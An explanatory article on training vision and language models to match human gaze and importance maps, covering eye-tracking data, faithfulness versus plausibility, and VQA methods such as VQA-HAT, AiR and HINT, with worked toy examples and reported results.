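# Supervising model attention with human gaze and importance annotations

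## Recorded human attention and how models are trained on it

Attention supervision and importance supervision train a neural network with two labels for each example, the correct answer and a human attention map. The map records where people looked, or which regions or words they marked or uncovered, while they did the same task. Researchers hope that a network pushed toward the evidence people use will learn fewer accidental patterns from its training data and so perform better on new data. They have tried this on visual question answering (VQA, answering a question about an image), text classification, medical images and robot control, and in 2026 on models that reason about images in writing.

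Training models on human annotations of importance predates modern deep learning. In the paper introducing *ERASER*, a benchmark of texts with human highlights, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) trace the idea to work from 2007 that penalized simple text classifiers for disagreeing with passages annotators had marked.

### What the recordings contain

An eye tracker samples the position of a person's gaze many times a second. The eye rests on one spot for a fraction of a second (a fixation), then jumps to the next. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) reports that people make about four voluntary eye movements a second and that the path differs substantially each time someone views an image. So most researchers discard the order of the fixations and add them up.

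Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used a typical method for images in *GazeAct*. They recorded the gaze of people steering a robot through its cameras, placed a Gaussian blob at each gaze point, and summed the blobs over a short time window. They then totaled the result within each patch of the image that the network treats as one unit, and divided by the grand total so that the patches' shares sum to one. The calculation for text is simpler. Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, summed the fixations on each word and divided by the reading time for the whole passage.

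Good eye trackers are expensive and restrict studies to a laboratory. Webcams are cheaper but less precise. In the webcam data that Brandl and colleagues used, median calibration accuracy ranged from 23.6% for English readers to 41.7% for German readers.

Researchers can also use a mouse instead of an eye tracker to record attention. In *BubbleView* (Kim, Bylinskii and colleagues, 2017), people see a blurred image and click to reveal small sharp circles. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016), people rubbed the blur away while answering a question. BubbleView clicks approximate fixations reasonably well on charts, photographs and web pages. But choosing where to click is slower and more deliberate than moving the eyes, which is why Kim and colleagues call the result an importance map.

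Highlighting is even more deliberate. Annotators mark the words or regions that they think justify the label, usually after they have decided on it. They agree fairly well, with Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) ranging from 0.62 to 0.85 on the six ERASER datasets with measured agreement. Highlights normally contain enough evidence to support the label, but not all of it. They also depend on the instructions. In one ERASER dataset, where annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, the rules for neutral pairs allowed highlights only in the second sentence.

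Gaze and highlights overlap only loosely. Brandl and colleagues used webcams to track people's gaze as they read a passage to answer a question, then measured how often a word in the answer drew more reading time than a word outside it. This happened about 60% of the time for English and Spanish and 70% for German, compared with 50% by chance. Excluding the worst-calibrated sessions and wrong answers barely changed the results, so webcam error probably doesn't fully explain the weak overlap, although the calibration cutoff was lenient.

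### Why gaze is not importance

Like plenty of other work, *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), a corpus of eye movements over chatbot responses, treats fixation duration as a measure of the importance readers assign to each word.

How long a reader looks at a word depends mostly on how hard the word is to process. Barrett and Hollenstein (2020), in *Sequence labelling and sequence classification with gaze*, describe reading data as highly correlated with cognitive load, which is different from relevance to a label. Rare words get long fixations, which *Longer Fixations, More Computation* (2023) gives as one reason human fixations helped a language model so little. For example, an unfamiliar surname in a film review can take a while to read but have no bearing on whether the reviewer liked the film.

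Skipping is even weaker evidence of how important a word is. Readers skip about 30% of words, and 10–15% of their eye movements go backward, according to *Eye movements when viewing advertisements*. *Lexical Processing Strongly Affects Reading Times But Not Skipping During Natural Reading* found that word length and distance from the previous fixation explain far more of the skipping than linguistic factors do. Readers may therefore skip a short word like "not" even when it reverses the meaning of a review.

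People looking at images spend much of their time searching. Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, point out that people may fixate on something to identify a target, inspect an attribute, reject a distractor or verify a conclusion, or may just be revisiting something they have already seen. *Contributions of distractor dwelling, skipping, and revisiting to age differences* found that in hard searches, people spend much of the time dwelling on distractors and returning to them. A map that adds up fixation time therefore gives distractors a lot of weight.

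People can also look at something and not notice it. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, and the last scan had a gorilla pasted into it. Twenty failed to report the gorilla. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* adds that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. Conversely, people can notice something without looking directly at it, because attention can move without the eyes and peripheral vision provides a lot of information. Radiologists who saw a chest X-ray for only 200 milliseconds still classified about 70% of cases correctly. Experts tend to look at less of an image as they improve, so a blank area in an expert's map may be one the expert took in at a glance.

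Gaze still lands on relevant evidence more often than chance would predict, which is enough for a training signal, although many of the resulting labels are wrong.

### Measuring what a network relies on

On the network's side, the obvious thing to compare with a human map is the attention weights. These are numbers a network computes to decide how much each region or token contributes to a later layer. A standard attention layer compares a query vector $q$ with a key vector $k_j$ for each region $j$, and converts the matches into weights that are positive and sum to one:

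$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vectors. The weights look very much like a gaze heatmap when drawn over the image, but they may not show what the network relies on. A toy model shows why.

Suppose the question is "Which game is being played?" and the image has three regions: a racket, a player and some grass. Each region supplies one feature, with values $r = 1$, $p = 1$ and $g = 2$. The score for the answer "tennis" is

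$$S = (0.6r + 0.3p + 0.1g) + 0.8p + \min(g, 1) = 2.9$$

The bracketed term represents the attention layer, with its weights fixed for simplicity. The other two terms represent paths that bypass it, which real networks also have.

Gradient importance is the derivative of $S$ with respect to a feature, which measures how much $S$ changes when that feature changes slightly. An occlusion test removes a region (here, by setting its feature to zero) and measures the drop in $S$. The last column is an invented human attention map, consistent with Das and colleagues' finding that people answering this question concentrate on the player and the racket.

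| Region | Attention weight | Gradient importance | Drop when removed | Human map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racket | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Player | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Grass | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

Each measure ranks a different region first. Attention weights rank the racket first and omit any influence that bypasses the attention layer. The gradient ranks the player first because it includes the player's second route, but it is zero for the grass because $\min(g, 1)$ is flat at $g = 2$. Only the occlusion test detects the effect of the grass, which it ranks first because removing the grass entirely lowers the score by a full point.

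Occlusion has weaknesses of its own. The removed region has to be replaced with something, and the choice of replacement matters. *VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) tried several and chose a vector of minus ones over the more usual zeros. Removing regions one at a time also misses duplicated evidence. If the racket and the player are each enough to support the model's answer, removing only one of them does not change that answer.

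Trained networks show the same disagreements. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights in text classifiers with gradients and with the effect of deleting single words. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), they found no consistent correlation. They could also often substitute quite different attention weights and get nearly the same output. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) reached the milder conclusion that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and not a safe indicator of it.

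### Plausibility, faithfulness and shortcuts

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of explanations that people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what people consider important, and faithful if it reflects what the model used to produce its output. The toy model's attention weights are plausible because they resemble the human map, but unfaithful because they don't show that the model relied on the grass. Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

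They also argue that nobody can assess faithfulness by inspecting an explanation and finding it sensible, because that only measures plausibility again. A test has to interfere with the input. DeYoung and colleagues propose one they call comprehensiveness. If $m(x)_j$ is the probability the model gives to its predicted class $j$, and $r$ is the set of words the explanation picks out, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

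where $x \setminus r$ is the text without those words. This is an occlusion test aimed at an explanation. A large drop means the chosen words mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg would have researchers report such results as degrees, since any explanation simplifies the model and will fail somewhere.

Resemblance to a human attention map is weak evidence that a model's attention map is faithful. It is hardly evidence at all when the model was trained to match human maps, because the loss rewards that resemblance.

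The grass in the toy model is a shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not the evidence the task is about. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks and fail under more challenging conditions. If most training photographs with grass show tennis matches, a model that predicts tennis whenever there is grass will score well until it is tested on cricket. Human maps mark the player and the racket, so training on them could help, but only if it changes what the network relies on. The table shows how easily the training could change something else.

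### The training objective

Nearly all the methods that add a penalty fit one formula:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, D(h, m)$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss for wrong answers, $h$ is the human map, $m$ is a map taken from the model, $D$ measures the mismatch between the two maps, and $\lambda$ sets how much the mismatch counts. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) gives a version with a third term that keeps the model's explanations simple regardless of what people marked.

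Three choices of $D$ are common:

$$D_{\text{sq}} = \sum_i (h_i - m_i)^2 \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_i h_i \log \frac{h_i}{m_i} \qquad D_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{i,j:\; h_i > h_j} \max(0,\, m_j - m_i)$$

Squared error penalizes a model equally for giving a region too much or too little attention. KL divergence is asymmetric and heavily penalizes a model that gives almost no attention to a region with a large human share. The ranking loss ignores the sizes of the values and penalizes only pairs of regions that the model ranks in the opposite order from humans. This suits gradients, which have no natural scale to match to a map of shares.

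With the toy model's attention weights as $m$, squared error is 0.02, KL divergence is about 0.024 and the ranking loss is zero. These losses leave almost nothing to correct, yet the grass still contributes 1.2 of the 2.9 points. Gradient importance does somewhat better as $m$, giving a ranking loss of 0.5, but all of that loss comes from placing the player above the racket and none from the grass. The grass adds to the loss only when the occlusion drops are used as $m$, contributing 0.7 of a total of 1.2.

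Attention supervision applies $D$ to the attention weights, which adds little computation because the network has already computed them. Pani and colleagues do this with KL divergence on a single layer. Importance supervision applies $D$ to an estimate of reliance, such as gradient importance. It takes more computation because training must differentiate a quantity that is itself a derivative.

Other methods change the input. Ying and colleagues hide everything people did not mark and train the model to still answer correctly. They also hide what people did mark and train the model to give an undecided output. Both loss terms measure the mismatch from the model's answers, so they need no explanation method. *Gaze Prompts* (2026) draws the gaze location into a robot's camera image, so the robot also needs a predicted gaze point at test time. In the newest variant, which uses language, Sarch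 and colleagues gave recorded fixations to a large model, had it write out reasoning steps tied to image coordinates, and trained a smaller model to reproduce the text. The human signal shapes the training examples, so no separate $D$ is necessary.

*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) objects to the penalty approach because the model's map is an unreliable proxy for what the model uses, the same problem as in the toy model, and because the two losses can pull the parameters in opposite directions and leave training stuck in a poor solution. Tuning $\lambda$ helps with the second problem but not the first. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the method performed well when the two losses were of similar size, and acceptably when they differed by a factor of about ten in either direction.

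### Why a gain needs a control signal

If accuracy rises by two points after researchers add $D$, the human maps may not be the cause. Any extra loss changes how a network trains. It can keep the network from overfitting the training answers, or concentrate its attention in a way that happens to suit the data, and it gives the researchers one more setting to tune. None of these effects requires the maps to be right. Ying and colleagues cite earlier VQA experiments in which the improvements persisted with random annotations.

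As a control, researchers repeat the same training, with the same loss and tuning effort, on targets that carry no information about the example. Random or uniform targets isolate the effect of the loss. A blob in the middle of every image tests for center bias, which is strong. Das and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.458 between such a blob and their human maps. Shuffled maps, each taken from another example, keep the typical shapes of human attention but remove the link to the image. Pani and colleagues add a tougher comparison, with targets from a model that predicts gaze. Those targets do carry information about the example, so if recorded human attention outperforms them, that is some evidence for the value of recording real people.

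A control can also make a model worse. Forcing attention to be uniform may hurt a network that needs to focus, and human maps would then outperform the control even if they didn't improve the model. The comparison therefore also needs a model trained without the extra loss. If a control matches the human maps, any gain over that model is still real, but it didn't come from the human data, and the next team can get it without paying for an eye tracker.

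Four questions, then, apply to every case, and a method can do well on one and badly on the next:

1. Did accuracy rise, compared with the same model trained without the extra loss?
2. Did the gain hold on shifted data, or did the training remove a known shortcut?
3. Would a meaningless signal have done as well?
4. Are the resulting explanations faithful, by a test that changes the input and watches the output?

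## Visual question answering: training attention maps to match human maps

Visual question answering (VQA) was a natural place to try attention supervision because its models already produced attention maps. A typical VQA system of 2016 divided an image into a 14 × 14 grid, computed an attention weight for each cell from the question, and chose an answer using the weighted sum of the cells' features. Researchers could compare those weights with a human attention map and train the model to match it. General-purpose vision-language models have since replaced these systems, so most of this work is now mainly of historical interest.

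### Maps made by sharpening a blurred image

Das and colleagues tested three versions of the interface in which people sharpen a blurred image with the mouse. In the first, people saw a question and sharpened regions until they could answer it. Some stopped too early. For example, a person asked how many players were visible might find two, answer "2" and never uncover the third. In the second version, people also saw the correct answer and had to sharpen as little as possible while leaving enough for someone else to answer. The third version also showed the original sharp image, so people had to imagine what someone without it would need.

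Das and colleagues then had new people answer the questions from the partly sharpened images. They got 75.2% right with images from the first version, 78.7% with the second and 71.2% with the third, against 80.0% with the full image. Das and colleagues therefore used the second version for their dataset, VQA-HAT, which has maps for 58,475 training questions and 1,374 validation questions. The workers who drew these maps knew the answer, so each map shows what they thought would justify it and is closer to a highlight than to a record of gaze.

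To compare these maps with a model's, Das and colleagues ranked the grid cells in each map by attention and correlated the two rankings. They repeated the comparison without the human maps that correlated positively with a blob in the center of the image.

| Source of the map | Correlation with human maps | Without center-biased human maps |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
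| Hierarchical co-attention network | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Saliency model that ignores the question | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Another person | 0.623 | not reported |

The saliency model predicts where people look when they view an image freely. It matched human maps better than both VQA models did, even though it had no access to the question, but only because both people and its predictions favor the center of the image. Once that advantage was removed, the VQA models matched human maps better, though the agreement was very low.

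A model with low agreement may still be using the right evidence. Das and colleagues point out that if the region showing a cat is enough to answer "What animal is present in the picture?", so is any larger region that contains it. Still, the gap between 0.26 and 0.62 looked like room for improvement.

### Training on predicted human maps

VQA-HAT covered only about a tenth of the questions in the original VQA dataset. *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering* (Qiao, Dong and Xu, 2017) addressed this by training one network to predict the annotators' attention maps, then using the predicted maps to train another.

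Qiao and colleagues' first network, the human attention network, takes an image and a question and produces three rough attention maps, which a small recurrent network merges sequentially into one. They trained it on VQA-HAT with squared error. Its maps reached a rank correlation of 0.668 with human maps, higher than the 0.623 between two people's maps. This can happen because a network trained on many people's maps can learn something like their average, which is often closer to any one person's map than another person's map is. Some of the 0.668 probably also comes from center bias, which a predictor can learn easily.

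Qiao and colleagues then ran this network on all of VQA v2.0, a newer dataset that pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers. This gave them a human-like map for every question, including the hundreds of thousands that no person had annotated.

Finally, they trained a VQA model on the answers and the generated maps together:

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda \left(\text{softmax}(W_h\, g(\alpha) + b_h) - \alpha'_h\right)^2$$

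Here, $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual loss for wrong answers, $\alpha'_h$ is the generated map, and $\alpha$ stands for the one or two attention maps that the VQA model computes. The function $g$ is another small recurrent network that merges the VQA model's maps, and $W_h$ and $b_h$ are learned parameters.

In this formula, the loss compares the human-like map with the output of the extra recurrent network, not with the softmax of $\alpha$, the weights that the VQA model uses to pool the image features. The extra network can learn to correct part of the mismatch, so the pooling weights only have to carry enough information for it to reconstruct the target.

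The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were small:

| VQA model | Yes/no | Number | Other | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attention map | −0.09 | +0.41 | +0.22 | +0.11 |
| Two attention maps | +0.14 | +0.42 | +0.09 | +0.15 |

Accuracy rose most on questions answered with a number, though from a low base of 37.5%. Qiao and colleagues took this as a sign that the trained attention covered the relevant objects more completely, which is plausible because counting requires finding every object. But giving the unsupervised model a second attention map raised its overall accuracy by 0.29 points, about twice the gain from the human-like maps. Qiao and colleagues trained no model on random or shuffled maps, so the small gain from the human-like maps can't be credited to their content.

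The method also did badly when another group tried it on different models and a different dataset.

### Supervising each step of the reasoning

In *AiR*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2020) thought that using a single map per question was part of the problem. To answer "Is there a bag to the left of the girl that is wearing jeans?", a person finds the jeans, then the girl, then the bag, but a single map has to mark all three at once.

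Chen and colleagues recorded 20 people wearing a headset with a built-in eye tracker. Each person read a question, viewed the image for three seconds and then answered. The 1,422 questions came from GQA, a dataset that generates questions from annotated objects and relationships. Each question therefore comes with its reasoning steps, and each object has a box around it. They chose questions whose relevant objects covered no more than 4% of the image, which forced people to search. People answered 77.6% of the questions correctly.

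To score an attention map, they rescaled it to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then averaged its values inside the boxes that a reasoning step requires. A score of 2 means attention inside the boxes is two standard deviations above the image's average. On steps that require identifying an object's attribute, attention maps from people who answered correctly scored 4.17, and maps from people who answered wrongly scored 2.03. Models that distributed attention over detected objects scored about 3 on these steps, and models that distributed it over a grid scored about 0.7.

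The order in which people looked at objects also mattered. Between one and two seconds into viewing, their fixations concentrated on the objects needed for the early steps. Over the next second, people who went on to answer correctly moved to the objects for the later steps, while the others' fixations became less accurate. The models put most of their attention on the final objects from the start.

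Chen and colleagues used the recordings for analysis and built the training targets from GQA's boxes. *AiR* is often grouped with work on human attention supervision, but its model never trained on gaze. At each step $t$, the model predicts a reasoning operation $r_t$, such as "select" or "compare", and an attention map $\alpha_t$. The loss covers both:

$$L = L_{\text{ans}} + \theta \sum_t L_{\alpha_t} + \phi \sum_t L_{r_t}$$

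$L_{\alpha_t}$ is the KL divergence from the map built from the boxes, and $L_{r_t}$ penalizes a wrong operation. The model averages the maps across all steps and uses the average to pool the image features, so $L_{\alpha_t}$ acts on the weights the model uses.

The full method improved all three VQA models they tried, by between 1.0 and 3.8 points. For one of them, UpDown, they also trained versions with parts of the loss removed, and versions with other groups' methods:

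| Training of UpDown | GQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 51.31 |
| Attention at each step, no operations | 50.33 |
| Operations at each step, no attention | 50.01 |
| Both, with one combined attention map | 52.84 |
| Both, at each step | 53.46 |
| Predicted human maps (Qiao and colleagues) | 49.96 |
| Objects mined from text descriptions | 52.96 |

Supervising attention alone made the model worse, even with accurate boxes for every step. Attention targets helped only when combined with annotations of the reasoning operations, which gaze doesn't provide. Splitting the map into steps, an idea drawn from the eye-tracking results, accounted for only 0.62 points of the gain.

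Training UpDown's attention to match predicted human maps lowered its score by 1.35 points and made its attention less accurate at every kind of step. Chen and colleagues think that a single map trained to cover all the important regions spreads attention over too much of the image. Another reason may be that Qiao and colleagues designed their method for a grid, whereas UpDown distributes attention over detected objects.

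The last row is unusual because training on objects mined from text raised answer accuracy by 1.65 points but made the model's attention less accurate on all eight kinds of step, by Chen and colleagues' own score. So attention supervision can improve a model's answers even when its attention gets worse.

*Attention in Reasoning* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the work, added a penalty for attention on distractors, defined as the objects mentioned most often in other questions about the same image. With this penalty, UpDown reached 53.74%, compared with 52.96% for training on the relevant objects alone.

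### Does agreement with gaze predict accuracy?

Das and colleagues noticed that the more accurate of their two models was also slightly more human-like, but two models are too few to establish a trend. *VQA-MHUG* (Sood, Kögel and colleagues, 2021) tested five models, all winners or runners-up of the annual VQA challenge between 2017 and 2020.

They used a laboratory eye tracker to record 49 people as they read questions and then viewed the images. Three people saw each of the 3,990 questions. To check that the gaze maps captured enough of the image to answer the questions, they hid everything outside the maps in 300 images and asked two new people the questions. Accuracy fell only from 63.9% to 62.4%.

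| Model | Accuracy (%) | Agreement on the image | Agreement on the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAN, grid features | 70.24 | 0.509 | −0.059 |
| MCAN, object regions | 67.24 | 0.602 | −0.042 |
| Pythia | 66.00 | 0.584 | 0.251 |
| BAN | 65.91 | 0.582 | −0.132 |
| MFB | 65.06 | 0.530 | 0.225 |

Among the four models that use object regions, image agreement rises with accuracy. The fifth model is the most accurate but has the lowest image agreement. Its correlation with the gaze maps is 0.509, barely above the 0.473 for a blob in the middle of the image. On the question text, the attention of two of the three most accurate models is essentially unrelated to human reading.

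Sood and colleagues also tested whether each model was more accurate on questions where its attention was more human-like. Agreement with human attention on the question text predicted accuracy for all five models, and agreement on the image predicted it for three. They concluded that making text attention more human-like would improve performance, but these correlations can't establish that. People and models may both attend to short, clear questions in similar ways and answer them correctly, in which case agreement would predict accuracy without causing it.

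Two years later, in *Multimodal Integration of Human-Like Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Sood, Kögel and colleagues, 2023), they multiplied a VQA model's attention scores by predicted human attention instead of adding a loss. Accuracy was 73.65% without human attention, 73.67% with it applied to the image only, 73.77% with it applied to the question only, and 73.98% with both.

The order fits their earlier finding that text matters more, but the differences are tiny. The image predictor estimated where people look in three seconds of viewing and did not use the question, which may be why it added almost nothing. The text predictor kept training along with the VQA model, so its final weights may no longer have resembled human reading. Placement mattered as much as whether they used human attention at all. Six other placements scored between 71.55% and 73.73%, some of them below the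 model with no human attention.

### Current vision-language models

Attention in newer models is harder to compare with human attention because these models have dozens of attention layers and write free-form answers. There is no single map to extract, and different ways of constructing one give very different results.

In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) used a form of occlusion test instead of attention weights. They searched for the pixels whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's answer and whose restoration best recovered it. On counting questions, the open model LLaVA-1.5 sometimes focused on the relevant region but misread it, sometimes missed the region and answered wrongly, and occasionally answered correctly from an irrelevant region. Xing and colleagues consider human attention of little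 use for analyzing models, because networks often reach their decisions by mechanisms different from people's. On one benchmark designed to require vision, blurring the whole image reduced the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30% for a quarter of the questions.

*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) combined attention weights with gradients across all layers. The resulting maps had a rank correlation with the human maps in VQA-HAT over 46% higher than that of earlier explanation methods. Much of the apparent difference between human and model attention can therefore come from the explanation method.

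Architecture also affects how closely model attention matches human gaze. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, trained four small captioning models on the same data and compared their attention with the gaze of 49 people describing the same images. Models that wrote captions with an older recurrent network reached 81–89% of the agreement between two people. Those that used a transformer, the design behind current models, reached 47–74%, even though Christian and colleagues picked the most human-like of each transformer's 32 attention heads. However, the recurrent models' maps were diffuse and changed less between tasks than human gaze did, so their high agreement may partly reflect a generic map that suits most images. The percentages also may not carry over from captioning to question answering.

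Researchers can also prompt a model to output the points where people would look, instead of extracting a map from inside it. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this with models that had not been trained for it, using the same images for two tasks, searching for an object and viewing freely. For one model, Qwen, the match with human fixations depended strongly on which model task was paired with which human task. This is consistent with predictions that shift with the task as human gaze does. A model that can predict where people look may still use other regions when it answers questions.

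Some researchers continue to train on gaze. *ChartGaze* (2025) used eye tracking to refine the attention of four vision-language models on yes/no questions about charts. Sarch and colleagues turn fixations into written reasoning, and a later section covers their work.

### When a better map changes nothing

Training a model's attention weights to match a human map perfectly may leave its behavior unchanged. Suppose training makes the weights in the earlier tennis example equal to the human map, so the attention loss falls to zero. The score for "tennis" is still 2.9, and removing the grass still lowers it by 1.2, because most of the grass's influence never went through the attention layer.

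Real VQA models of this period were less extreme. In UpDown, image features reach the answer only through the attention-weighted sum. Chen and colleagues found in 2022 that replacing a trained model's attention with random maps lowered accuracy by 7.39 points, while replacing it with attention to the correct objects raised accuracy by 8.00 points. But the question also influences the answer directly, so the model can still guess from the wording. Chen and colleagues found that some correct answers came from such guesses, and others came from attending to a wrong object that happened to suggest the right answer. In other cases, the model attended to the right object, such as a policeman, but failed to recognize it.

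Newer models can also attend to the right region and still answer incorrectly. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) found that, on questions about text in images, four models attended to the region containing the answer about equally strongly whether they answered correctly or not. *Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026) reports that models with more attention on the target region are more accurate, at least on part of GQA. The two findings are compatible because the first compares questions within a model and the second compares models. A better model may have both better attention and better recognition, and training attention would improve only the attention.

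The training experiments don't show how much of this applies to them. Qiao and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Sood and colleagues all tested on data much like their training data, not on VQA-CP, where the common answers change between training and test. None of them trained on random or shuffled maps, or removed image regions to check whether supervision had changed the evidence a model relied on. HINT, a 2019 method, supervises gradient importance instead of attention in an attempt to change that reliance directly. Its developers compared it with attention supervision.

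## HINT: ranking image regions by their effect on the answer

*Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT). HINT penalizes a model if the correct answer's score is more sensitive to a region people considered unimportant than to one they considered important.

The base model, UpDown, receives an image as up to 36 overlapping boxes from an object detector, each described by a vector of numbers. It was first trained normally on questions and answers, then fine-tuned with HINT. The human maps came from Das and colleagues and covered about 6% of the questions in the VQA dataset.

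### Scoring the boxes

The human maps give a value to each pixel, but UpDown works with boxes. For a box $r$ of area $a_r$ in an image of $h \times w$ pixels, Selvaraju and colleagues computed the average value of the human map $A$ inside and outside the box:

$$E_{\text{in}}(r) = \frac{1}{a_r} \sum_{(i,j) \in r} A_{ij} \qquad E_{\text{out}}(r) = \frac{1}{hw - a_r} \sum_{(i,j) \notin r} A_{ij}$$

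The human score of the box is the inside average as a share of the two:

$$s_r = \frac{E_{\text{in}}(r)}{E_{\text{in}}(r) + E_{\text{out}}(r)}$$

A score of 0.5 means the box received as much human attention per pixel as the rest of the image. Suppose a box covers 10% of the image and contains 40% of the map's total. Its inside average is 4 times the average for the whole image and its outside average is about 0.67 times, so it scores 4/4.67, or about 0.86. A box that contains all of the map's attention scores 1 even if it also includes a lot of background, so the score doesn't reward tight boxes.

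The model's importance for the same box is a sum of derivatives:

$$\alpha_r = \sum_i \frac{\partial o_{\text{gt}}}{\partial P_i^r}$$

Here $o_{\text{gt}}$ is the score of the correct answer and $P_i^r$ is the $i$-th number in the box's vector. The sum measures how fast the score changes when every number in the vector rises by the same small amount. Positive and negative derivatives can cancel, so a box can strongly affect the score and still have an importance near zero.

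Selvaraju and colleagues always used the correct answer here, even when the model preferred another. Nobody had drawn maps of the evidence for wrong answers, and it is hard to say what would count as such evidence.

### The ranking loss

HINT compares the human scores with the model's importances using the ranking loss described earlier, here called $L_{\text{rank}}$. For each pair of boxes that the model ranks in the opposite order from people, the loss adds the difference between the model's importances for the two boxes.

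With 36 boxes there are 630 pairs to check. An invented example with three boxes, for the question "Did he hit the ball?", shows the calculation:

| Box | Human score | Model importance |
|---|---|---|
| Bat | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Player | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Crowd | 0.2 | 0.3 |

People scored the bat above both the player and the crowd, but the player's importance is 0.3 higher than the bat's and the crowd's is 0.2 higher. The player and the crowd are in the right order, so that pair adds nothing and the loss is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The bat appears in both misordered pairs, so raising its importance reduces the loss twice as fast as lowering either of the others. If the other two stay where they are, the loss reaches zero once the bat's importance passes 0.4.

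Shrinking the importances also reduces this loss. Dividing all three by ten cuts it to 0.05 but leaves the order just as wrong. A model that ignored the image completely would have zero importance for every box and a ranking loss of zero, so the ranking loss alone doesn't make a model use the image.

HINT also includes the usual loss for wrong answers:

$$L_{\text{HINT}} = L_{\text{rank}} + \lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

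In this formula, $\lambda$ multiplies the task loss, so a larger value gives the human maps less influence. The task loss works against the shrinking because a model that ignores the image will get many training questions wrong. This safeguard is imperfect, since a model can often guess the answer from the question alone.

Accuracy depends heavily on $\lambda$, which sets the balance between the two terms. In a preprint version of the paper, Selvaraju and colleagues tried four values on VQA-CP, where UpDown alone scored 39.48%. Accuracy was 42.0% with $\lambda = 1$, 47.7% with 10, 40.0% with 100 and 40.13% with 1,000. The best figure is identical to the test accuracy reported in that version, which suggests that they chose $\lambda$ on the test set. Applying the ranking loss to only five boxes gave 41.44%, while 20 boxes gave 47.15%, which was most of the gain.

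### Why the update needs second-order gradients

Normal training differentiates the loss with respect to each parameter $\theta$ of the network. HINT's ranking loss is built from importances that are already derivatives, so training has to differentiate them again:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{rank}}}{\partial \theta} = \sum_r \frac{\partial L_{\text{rank}}}{\partial \alpha_r} \sum_i \frac{\partial^2 o_{\text{gt}}}{\partial \theta \, \partial P_i^r}$$

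In the example, the first factor is −2 for the bat and 1 for each of the other boxes. The second factor measures how a change in the parameter would change a box's importance.

For example, a network with one parameter $\theta$ and one input feature $P$ might have the score $\theta P^2$. Normal training raises the score using its derivative with respect to $\theta$, which is $P^2$. HINT raises the feature's importance, which is the score's derivative with respect to $P$, or $2\theta P$. To do this, it uses the derivative of $2\theta P$ with respect to $\theta$, which is $2P$. Selvaraju and colleagues used the software library PyTorch, which computes these second derivatives automatically.

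The importances depend on every layer between the boxes and the answer, so HINT can adjust all of those layers, whereas attention supervision adjusts only the ones that compute the attention weights.

UpDown's attention-weighted sum shows why this could matter. If the attention weights stay fixed, the importance of a box is

$$\alpha_r = a_r G$$

where $a_r$ is the box's attention weight and $G$ is the summed sensitivity of the answer to the pooled image vector and is the same for every box. Attention supervision trains $a_r$ but not the later layers that determine $G$. If those layers rely on the question, $G$ can be close to zero, and it makes little difference which boxes get the attention. If $G$ is negative, a perfect attention ranking even produces a reversed gradient ranking. (The full gradient has a further term, because changing a box also changes the attention weights.)

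### Accuracy on shifted and unshifted data

The main test was VQA-CP, where the most common answer to "What sport" questions might be "tennis" in the training set but "volleyball" in the test set. Selvaraju and colleagues compared HINT with UpDown alone and with a version that applied the same ranking loss to the attention weights. They also quoted results for an adversarial method that uses no human maps. It trains the model's representation of the question to make it hard for a second network to predict the answer from that representation alone.

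| Training of UpDown | VQA-CP overall (%) | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQAv2 overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 39.49 | 45.21 | 11.96 | 42.98 | 62.85 |
| Attention supervision | 39.37 | 43.02 | 11.89 | 45.00 | 63.24 |
| Adversarial, no human maps | 41.17 | 65.49 | 15.48 | 35.48 | 62.75 |
| HINT | 46.73 | 67.27 | 10.61 | 45.88 | 63.38 |

HINT raised overall accuracy on VQA-CP by 7.24 points, while attention supervision lowered it slightly. HINT still gained about 5 points when trained with a quarter of the human maps (1.5% of the VQA dataset).

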